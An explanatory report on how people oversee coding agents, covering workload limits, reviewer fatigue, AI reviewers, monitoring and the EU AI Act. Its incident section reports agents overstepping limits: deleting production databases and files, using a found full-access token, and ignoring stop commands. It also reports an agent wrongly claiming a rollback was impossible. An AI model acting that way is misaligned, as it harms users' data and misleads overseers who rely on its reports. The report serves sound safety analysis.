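Osmani also blames the worry that an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes may be going wrong without any sign. People in Wickens and colleagues' drone simulator likewise went back to watching the gauges when their automatic monitor missed faults. For developers like Osmani, an unreliable monitor takes up attention even during hours when nothing fails.

Tired developers can also fail to notice that they are reviewing less carefully. Osmani describes a session that starts well with two agents and grows to four, until by noon the developer is accepting results without careful review. He writes that it "feels like productivity". None of these accounts measures whether tired developers let more errors through, but they probably do, since people in Dissanayake's experiment spent less time on the tasks where they missed the defect.

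Agents can work all night, which makes it hard for the people running them to stop. In April, Willison said he had talked to many people who were losing sleep because they stayed up to start more tasks, and he compared the attraction to gambling. By November he was describing himself as in a state of "AI mania" and unable to put the tools down (Rachitsky, 2026, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*). A developer who works alone has to decide when to stop, unlike a Waymo assistant, whose shift ends at a fixed time.

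In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, although 58% found it very demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

### Four agents and four drones

The interviews and Osmani's limit suggest that people who still check the work themselves usually run about two to four agents. This is close to the four drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment and a little below the four to six robots that Crandall and Cummings's participants did best with. These similar numbers aren't enough to show that people can supervise about four of anything.

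The match is weak evidence for that. Cummings and Mitchell chose the number four themselves, and the range for robots came from eight-minute missions. Long and colleagues looked for people who ran more than two agents. Limited screen space or a lack of separate tasks may have kept the number of agents down.

The basic fan-out formula also gives a result between two and four for any machine that can run alone for one to three times as long as a person takes to attend to it. A robot that runs for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 4, as does an agent that runs for 90 minutes and then needs 30, which means the two could have the same limit even if they had little else in common.

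Better displays and commands to whole groups helped people supervise more robots, and ParallelPilot and orchestrators seem to do the same for agents. This suggests that noticing problems and giving instructions limit both kinds of supervision. But Osmani's limit would also rise if results were easier to check. If each review took 10 minutes instead of 30, he could review nine results in 90 minutes instead of three. The drone and robot experiments had no comparable review step.

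### Who writes these accounts

People whose agents built an application in 78 hours have more reason to publish an article about it than people whose agents produced a mess. The writers are also unusually skilled. Willison (2026), an engineer for 27 years, says on *Lenny's Podcast* that his engineering skills are the reason he can operate agents so fast. A less experienced developer might manage fewer agents, or run just as many and catch fewer mistakes.

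Several of the writers have commercial interests, and they disclose most of them. Bronsdon's newsletter carries ads for an AI memory product, and he has consulted for a company that supplies some of the models he uses. Zehentleitner created the tool his agents used to record their decisions. McKenzie's client, the hedge fund, has a large stake in Anthropic. Both interview studies come from Microsoft, which sells a coding agent. Willison's site has carried an ad for a company that sells code review, so commercial interests can also favour the opposite message.

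The reports of fatigue are more convincing than the output figures, because they come from enthusiasts who have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. Output, such as Groth's 5,001 commits in two weeks across all his projects, is easy to count, and the figures are probably accurate, but they don't measure defects. Groth also published his account only about two weeks after the period it covers, whereas one failure in the personal-assistant system described earlier went unnoticed for 60 days.

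## What incidents show about speed and the lack of physical limits

Some failures do damage because nobody notices them for weeks. In others, the user notices within minutes, but the harm is already done. Since 2025, several people have publicly described how an AI agent deleted their data, and their accounts show how much time a supervisor would have had to step in.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing. When he later returned to the project, he found that the agent had erased the database, according to a press article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held live data on more than 1,200 executives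 and over 1,190 companies.

The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". Lemkin could hardly have stopped it in that time even if he had been watching.

The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered data he would have given up on if he had believed the agent. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject. An agent's report can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

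Replit responded by separating an app's development database from the one its users depend on. It also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but can't change anything.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

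1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at the hosting company Railway.
3. To do so it needed a token, a key that lets a program use a service, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account.
4. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production database. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

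The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but too slow to stop the deletion.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong because a language model will produce a plausible reason whenever someone asks for one.

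The backups seemed to be gone too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

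Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but the command for programs, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through this command were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway gave the command the same 48-hour delay (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

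### When the user is watching

In February 2026, Summer Yue noticed an agent's mistake while it was happening and still had trouble stopping it. Yue is director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

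Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on, so she had to run to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. According to her account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later promised it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is unreliable if the next compaction can remove it too.

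In a case from September 2026, the developer had less time to react. The developer had given Claude Code 11 repair tasks on a program for analysing stock options, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the copy contained 614 folders that were only pointers to the developer's real files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which should have been deleted.

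The other 48,218 were live files, and the whole deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This warning was honest and prompt, but it came too late to help. The agent had also destroyed the stored file history that could have restored the files. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

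| Incident | How long the damage took | What the agent reported | What limited or undid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Seconds, by the agent's account | That it had deleted the data and a rollback wouldn't work | The data turned out to be recoverable |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | That it had guessed instead of checking | Railway recovered the data |
| Yue's inbox | Long enough to run to the computer | That it had broken her instruction | Yue shut down its processes |
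| Stock-options project | 103 seconds | That it had broken something | Apparently nothing |

### Between two looks

A supervisor with several agents is usually looking at a different one when something goes wrong. Suppose she has five agents, and each takes one action every ten seconds, such as reading a file or running a command. If she spends two minutes on each agent in turn, she is away from each one for eight minutes and misses 48 of its actions. If she spends 16 minutes on each, as in the earlier example with reviews, she is away for 64 minutes and misses 384.

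To catch a nine-second deletion by watching, she would have to check each agent again within nine seconds. That leaves just over two seconds for each of the other four, which isn't enough to read a command. Even a person with one agent would struggle to read, understand and stop an unexpected command in nine seconds.

But the number of actions is a poor measure of the danger. Most of the 48 actions would probably be harmless, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command. A robotaxi also makes many steering and braking decisions between exchanges with a remote assistant.

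Slower agents wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, quotes an agent's message that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed all the source code. The user had time to stop the command but apparently saw no sign that anything was wrong. This resembles the unnoticed problems in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment more than a problem of machine speed.

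### Stopping and undoing

When it's unclear what to do, a vehicle can usually slow down or pull over, and a robotaxi does so even when it can't reach a remote assistant. Most of the danger comes from the car's movement, so stopping removes much of it. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't reverse those it has already taken. If someone had shut down the PocketOS agent in the tenth second, the database would already have been gone.

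An agent also has no safe way to stop, comparable to a vehicle pulling over to the side of the road, unless someone builds one. Yue's agent had nothing that made it stop when it lost her instruction, and her commands to stop went to the same software that was failing to follow her instructions. A control outside the agent stopped it.

One substitute for the roadside is a separate workspace, where mistakes can't reach anything important. Replit, for example, divides development databases from live ones. Such a workspace can fail. In the stock-options project, the workspace looked like a copy, but its pointers led to the live files, so the instructions described a separation that the file system didn't enforce.

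Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do even when it misunderstands its task. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used them. Crane says every Railway token effectively had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project existed, but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. By either account, a token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

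Delayed execution gives a person more time to intervene without slowing the agent's work. With a 48-hour delay, Crane would have had about 19,000 times as long to react, and the message he sent after ten minutes would have come well in time. The delay helps only if somebody notices within two days, which is likely when a booking system stops working and much less likely when an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens. It also can't undo an email that has already been sent, though a mail program can hold messages before sending them.

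Backups remain useful for longer, provided the command that destroys the data can't destroy them too. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup in that case. The project had a version history, but it was on the same computer and the agent could access it.

With these measures, a supervisor no longer needs to react within seconds, but somebody has to know which actions the system can undo and for how long. Lemkin's agent lacked this information, as did Crane when he restored his three-month-old copy.

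### Asking first

Permission prompts deliberately slow an agent down by making it stop before a command that might do harm and wait until a person approves or refuses it. The person can take as much time as she needs, however fast the agent is, and a possible mistake becomes a request like those a robotaxi sends.

An approval prompt may never appear, though. *CRITICAL BUG*, a complaint about Antigravity, says that the tool's default settings let it run commands automatically, so it wiped a hard drive without asking. PocketOS had rules telling its agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing in Railway's system enforced them. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a similar case in which the investor Nick Davidov gave an agent permission to delete only temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos.

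A person can also approve the wrong thing. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The move relied on Terraform, which creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop meant the software couldn't tell which systems were real, so it created duplicates.

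Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates. It suggested Terraform's "destroy" command and he approved it, according to BestHub. The command removed both the duplicates and the live platform, including its database. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls asking the agent where the database was and being told it was gone.

The daily backups appeared to be missing as well, but AWS found a hidden one and restored it within 24 hours. One table held 1,943,200 records. Like Lemkin and Crane, Grigorev was lucky to recover his data in a way he hadn't known was available. A hosting company can't restore files that exist only on someone's laptop.

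Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it and could take as long as he liked to consider the command, but he needed to know which systems it would remove. He wrote afterwards that he had over-relied on the agent. Crane wants hosting companies to make people type the name of whatever they are about to delete, or confirm by text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. Typing a name might also have made Grigorev notice that the command covered the live platform.

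Frequent prompts create a different problem, approval fatigue, in which people say yes out of habit. If one action in 20 needs permission, the five agents from before, which together take 30 actions a minute, would send their supervisor 90 prompts an hour. Spending ten seconds on each would take up a quarter of her time. If each needed a full minute of thought, an hour's prompts would take an hour and a half, so the agents would spend much of their time waiting.

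If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, she sees one about every 11 hours, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. With so many false alarms, she may respond more slowly, as people did in Wickens and colleagues' drone simulator, or start approving prompts without looking.

The strength of this effect depends on how many prompts people approve and how many of those they have read, and neither number appears in the incident accounts. Two findings suggest it could be substantial. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, over half of the developers who received a warning still accepted sabotaged code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* concludes from its interviews that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". But a high approval rate wouldn't by itself prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval.

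### How quickly a fleet can grow

Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026, to 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) describes some of the limits on its growth. Waymo is importing 5,100 vehicles from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, and faces high tariffs and a US ban on Chinese cars that contain connected or self-driving software. With Waymo's sensors, each vehicle costs an estimated $98,000 to $115,000. The company must also prepare every new city, and state regulators can restrict where its cars drive.

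Herger reported in October that Waymo's fleet would probably reach 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year, but in November it was still far from that. The plan for the end of 2027 is about 20,000. At February's ratio of one assistant on duty for every 43 vehicles, Waymo would then need about 470 assistants on duty at a time, compared with about 105 for November's fleet. The company would have to hire many people, but it knows this more than a year ahead.

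A developer gets no such notice. If she runs five agents and lets each start three helpers, she has 20 agents within minutes, although she never decided to supervise that many. Patrick McKenzie, who gets ten new agents by sending a short message, at least asks for them. An orchestrator may start agents without anyone asking. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are too busy, but the developer's 20 agents keep working however far behind she is.

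New agents can also get access that no one granted them. Every robotaxi needs its own sensors and has to fit within the operator's permits, but an agent that starts on the same computer as another may be able to read the same files, including any tokens in them. If PocketOS had run ten agents on that machine, all ten might have been able to find the token used to delete the database.

Computing power and money still limit the use of agents. Twenty agents use roughly twenty times as much computing as one if they do similar work, and eventually a subscription quota or a budget stops them. Even Anthropic, whose number of code changes is growing rapidly, describes its infrastructure as a bottleneck. The OpenAI run shows that an organisation with enough computing power can use about 10,000 agents, but few developers could pay for that.

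Companies can impose limits too. Railway's customers, for example, can mark part of a system as restricted, so that only administrators can see its settings and logs. Administrators can also switch off certain actions for everyone else. These controls limit what agents can reach, but they don't limit how many agents one person is responsible for. A budget does cap the number, but the cap may be well above what a supervisor can keep track of.

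Vehicle fleets can also change suddenly, despite their physical limits. Buying another thousand cars takes months, but a faulty software release can reach most of a fleet at about the same time, as Waymo's school bus errors showed.

Much digital work is also easier to reverse than a collision. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all recovered their data, whereas no company can undo hitting someone with a car. A temporary loss of data can still have permanent consequences. Railway restored PocketOS's bookings, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday working without them.

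Some losses appear to be permanent. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work and says the premiere had to move.

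### How often this happens

These incidents don't show how common such failures are. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. If those were all the cases in a million agent sessions, the rate would be about one in 5,300. In a billion sessions, it would be about one in 5.3 million. Estimating the actual rate requires knowing how many sessions there were and how many failures went unreported.

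The cases that reach the public are also unusual. Lemkin, Crane, Yue, Grigorev and the owner of the stock-options project all chose to describe what happened to them, and people are more likely to share a story about a database deleted in nine seconds than one about an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question. A company that loses data this way may prefer to say nothing. Slow or subtle damage is less likely to be reported because its victims may not know about it. Fast, dramatic failures are therefore probably a smaller share of all agent failures than the known incidents suggest.

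Incident databases can get even the outcome wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which an AI system partly wrote, lists permanent data loss as a consequence, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but Railway has since restored the data. A count of permanent losses based on such entries would be too high.

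Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for robotaxis from reported crashes and mileage. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that for many failures of single agents there is no agreed way to measure how often they occur. A useful rate for agents would need a count of the times an agent could have done serious damage, such as every session with access to live data, and a record of what it did each time.

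## What limited span implies for the design of oversight

When agents produce more work than one person can review, an organisation can limit the amount, check only part of it, hand some checking to software, or make results easier to check. Each of these choices lets different errors through. The organisation also has to keep its reviewers able to do the job.

### Limiting the work that waits for review

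A cap on review time fits the problem better than a cap on the number of agents. Suppose a developer can spend four hours a day on careful review. If each review takes 16 minutes, she can review 15 results a day. An agent that needs 40 minutes per task can finish 12 tasks in an eight-hour day. She can therefore keep up with little more than one agent working continuously, or with five that finish three tasks each. If each review took four minutes, she could keep up with five agents working all day.

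A review should take longer when the stakes are higher. She might allow an hour for a change to payment software, 16 minutes for an ordinary feature and four minutes for a prototype. Two payment changes, five features and ten prototypes would then fill her four hours.

Reid and colleagues recommend a cap of this kind on each reviewer's load for each risk level and period. When the load exceeds the cap, the organisation slows or pauses its agents or adds reviewers, much as Zoox does with its robotaxis.

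Software outside the agents has to enforce the cap, since agents can start other agents. Foster suggests giving agents budgets and asks which limits should carry over when one agent delegates to another. If a limit on review time carried over and five agents each started three helpers, all twenty would share the review time budgeted for the original five.

A cap on how many agents each person oversees leaves agents idle, and this delay matters more as the agents get faster. Suppose a process takes 90 minutes of agent time and ten minutes of human time. If the agents become ten times faster, the whole process takes 19 minutes, and more than half of that is human time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this effect, along with competition, will push AI companies to remove the remaining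 human steps. It quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Evidence that the other safeguards work is a better reason to raise a cap than having idle agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening what an agent may do only where evidence shows that people or software can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

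### What a sample can and can't do

A developer has 50 results that agents have reported as successes, and time to read ten. If 7% of such reports are false, as in Advani's customer-service data, ten random results have a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of including at least one false success. On average, the 50 results contain 3.5 false successes. Because she reads a random fifth of the results, she finds on average a fifth of the false successes, or 0.7, and misses the other 2.8.

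Sampling is more useful for measuring how often agents are wrong than for catching their errors. Ten results are too few to measure the error rate, because even if a quarter of all results were false, a supervisor would find none among ten about 6% of the time. With 100 random checks, she can estimate a rate of 7% to within about five percentage points either way. The precision depends mainly on how many results she checks, so with 100 checks she can estimate the rate almost as precisely for 10,000 results as for 1,000. But on average she would find only a hundredth of the errors among 10,000 results, compared with a tenth of those among 1,000.

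*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies similar arithmetic to audits of whether people understand AI-written work. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, a 99% chance requires 64 audits at a failure rate of 7% and 459 at 1%.

Finding one error can still be valuable if other errors have the same cause, as with Waymo's school bus violations. A developer who traces a false success to a misleading standing instruction can correct the instruction and have the agents redo the affected tasks. If the agent instead misread one request, she learns much less about the other results.

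Sampling by risk finds more errors than sampling at random when the signs of risk are reliable. With a classifier as good as Advani's, the developer would find about 2.5 of the 3.5 false successes by reading five flagged results, compared with 0.7 by reading ten at random. The advantage shrinks when the work differs from the classifier's training data.

Reviewers who fall behind can also use risk to decide what to read first. In a simulation of AI decisions about allocating scarce resources, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) found that an overloaded AI auditor reached far fewer cases but judged those about as well as before. Moving risky cases to the front of the queue recovered part of the lost coverage without extra capacity.

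However, a developer who reads only risky-looking results will keep missing errors in the ones that look safe, and she can't estimate how many she has missed. *Comprehension Audits* therefore recommends choosing some audits at random. With time for ten checks per batch, she could read the five riskiest results and five random ones from the rest. After 20 batches, she would have 100 random checks from which to estimate how often the lower-risk results contain errors.

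### How much AI reviewers catch

Another AI model can read every result, which no person can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs such reviewers find, using 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later found and fixed. The AI reviewer wasn't told there was a bug, and it succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

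Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second result is stronger evidence for AI review, because those bugs had already got past whatever checks the project used. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs in the test. They count people as catching every bug found before merging and none of those found later, so the figure doesn't predict how much a human reviewer would add on new code. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

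The reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 pull requests from a large company. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% at the company. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than expected because they tend to miss the same things. Yang and colleagues pooled reviews from three models that each found 56% to 58% of the bugs alone. If their misses had been independent, at least one model would have found about 92% of the bugs, but the pooled review found about 60%. The agent that combined the findings may have discarded some correct ones, but the gap is too large to suggest that the misses were close to independent.

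AI reviewers can miss the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Advani's AI judges similarly relied on how agents described their own work. Running the code can reveal such a mistake, but the reviewers did this in only about 8% of their steps. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and diagnosed the bug correctly in 56.2%, so finding the right file was rarely the problem.

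Adding a reviewer model from another developer may help catch errors, though it isn't clear why. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than a different point of view.

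It matters more that an agent doesn't audit itself. In the resource-allocation simulation, agents that checked their own decisions objected to fewer than 1% of them, while a separate AI auditor objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule it applied.

How much AI reviewers find also depends on what they review. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole software projects for bugs, with no particular change to examine. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on the standing instruction files developers write for their agents.

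| Study | What the AI reviewed | Known problems it found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pull requests to open-source projects | 71.9% with the best model |
| Song | Programs, tutorials and scripts | 42.7% to 56.7% with two reviews |
| *PROBE* | Whole software projects | At most 20.8% |
| *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* | Instructions for agents | 1.3% to 3.9% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. *PROBE*, for instance, counted only bugs that the project's maintainers later fixed, and most of the other bugs the agents reported were also real. But the result for instruction files is so low that different methods are unlikely to fully explain it. The reviewers did best at spotting outdated instructions, but found only 6% to 7% of them. They mostly missed concerns that depended on what developers knew but hadn't written down.

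### When AI decides what people see

An AI reviewer that only adds comments can help people find errors, and at worst wastes some of their time. One that decides which results people see can also hide errors from them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) similarly concludes that the models may be useful for generating comments on research manuscripts under human oversight, but not for screening them.

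AI companies already rely on such filters to watch for harmful behaviour by their own agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. After further AI filtering, people use AI summaries to choose about 50 of them to read. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reach a further review. These figures describe safety monitoring, so they don't show how much of the agents' code people read.

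If one transcript in 10,000 were dangerous, people reading 50 a week at random would find one about every four years, so they need monitors to select what they read. But reading the selected transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones the monitors missed. To learn that, a company has to insert known examples of bad behaviour and count how many reach a person.

### Putting human effort first

The weak results on instruction files suggest that people should spend more of their time on what agents read before they start. An AI reviewer can check code against a specification, but not against a requirement that nobody wrote down.

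Work on specifications and tests can also save time on many later reviews. Suppose a developer spends two hours writing tests for a recurring kind of task, and each review then takes six minutes instead of 16. She recovers the two hours after 12 reviews. For a task that agents will do only once, reading the result is usually quicker than writing tests.

The tests have to examine what the agent did to the system. Zhu and Cai warn against asking the same model whether it succeeded. The specification, like the statement of a theorem in Lean, also needs careful review, preferably by a second person, because a mistake in it can mislead every agent that uses it.

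Permissions reduce the number of errors that people have to catch in time. Foster argues that nobody can verify in advance everything an agent might decide to do, so developers should build its environment to block dangerous actions. The restricted token that PocketOS needed would have blocked them in this way.

For actions that remain possible but are hard to undo, a person has to decide before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described how agents use tools and 37 described records of agents' actions, but only six showed where someone could step in before an action. Four clearly described an independent check of the result, and two described how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have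 safeguards that they don't publish, so these counts measure only what outsiders can see.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

A person who writes specifications and judges difficult cases still has to understand the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents gradually erodes this understanding. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves and lose track of the details. They are then least prepared when something unusual happens, which is when the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in industrial control in 1983.

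Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agents worse. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve fluent summaries without checking them, training will reward fluency. This would make agents harder to oversee, though nobody intended it.

Studies of people who use AI or other automation report weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of skill. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced connectivity between brain regions. Developers who supervise coding agents say they feel distant from the code they review. But brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how well someone finds bugs, and the developers may feel distant because there is so much code. The most direct test, which is still missing, would follow people who supervise agents for months and measure whether they catch fewer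 errors.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, they reply, whereas an agent carries out a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. Agents are also changing faster than people can adapt.
- **Better displays and explanations will solve the problem.** They agree that these are necessary, but people often don't read explanations closely, and a better display doesn't prevent fatigue after hours of approvals.
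- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on if the people giving feedback have stopped checking.

Proposed changes to how people work include compulsory breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Shifts are harder to arrange for developers than for robotaxi assistants, but good specifications would help a colleague take over a developer's agents. Half a day of practice a week takes up a tenth of a developer's working time, and a company that counts merged pull requests will see it as lost output.

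Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and taking missed errors as a sign that someone needs a break or retraining. Measuring one person's performance takes many planted errors. If a developer sees one a week and catches 40% of them, after a year her true catch rate could still be about 13 percentage points higher or lower. A team of ten would give an equally precise average in about five weeks. Measuring teams also reduces the risk, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, that employers will use such data to monitor and rank their staff.

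### The case against reading everything

The software researcher Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, yet studies from before AI agents found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and often miss deep errors in logic. Agents can read the whole change, its history and its tests at any hour. If people must still approve everything, Monperrus expects the queue to grow and reviewers to approve changes without real scrutiny. Evidence from the company that doubled its output partly supports this prediction, since the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell by almost half.

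Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which the law makes a named person responsible. Agents would approve the rest and refer uncertain cases to people. One objection is that AI reviewers can miss defects. Monperrus replies that several independent agents, possibly based on different models, should have to agree before they approve a change. Another objection is that a model may overlook the same kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and Monperrus proposes security reviews by specialised models to address this.

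Yang and colleagues' results support part of this case. AI reviewers found most of the bugs that had escaped earlier checks. They were relatively better than people at finding severe bugs, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. But pooling different models hardly helped, which weakens the reply about missed defects. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should work without human review only on small, narrowly defined, low-stakes changes. Newer models may justify a wider range, which a company can check by testing them on its own past bugs.

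Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks, and they would save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Neither side defends approving hundreds of results at a glance. They disagree about whether people who no longer read routine work can still handle the difficult cases. Monperrus expects developers to become better at specifying and judging whole systems, although he concedes that teams may lose informal ways of passing on knowledge and will need mentoring or pair programming to replace them. Mitchell and colleagues expect developers' judgement to decline unless employers maintain it.

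The existing evidence favours ending compulsory review of every routine change, but not ending human review of routine work altogether. Reviewing a random sample can measure what the automatic checks miss and, if the reviewer works through each sampled change thoroughly, keep her familiar with ordinary code. It is unknown whether a few changes a week are enough practice.

### What a legal duty can require

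Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply yet. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

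The duty won't cover most coding agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Annex III lists areas such as education, employment and the administration of justice, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee.

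Suppose a recruiter oversees 20 agents that each screen 50 applicants a day. If she reviewed all 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she would have about 29 seconds for each. She could override any of them but would have almost no time to find out which were wrong. In practice, "effectively" should require that she have enough time to notice serious errors and correct them before they harm someone, but not that she read every application. Her employer could show that oversight works by having her thoroughly review a random sample of rejections and by recording how many planted errors she catches.

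The Act puts little pressure on her employer to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. The deployer usually also decides how many agents each person oversees. A provider could state a maximum workload in its instructions, which deployers generally have to follow, but it's uncertain how far that obligation extends to oversight.

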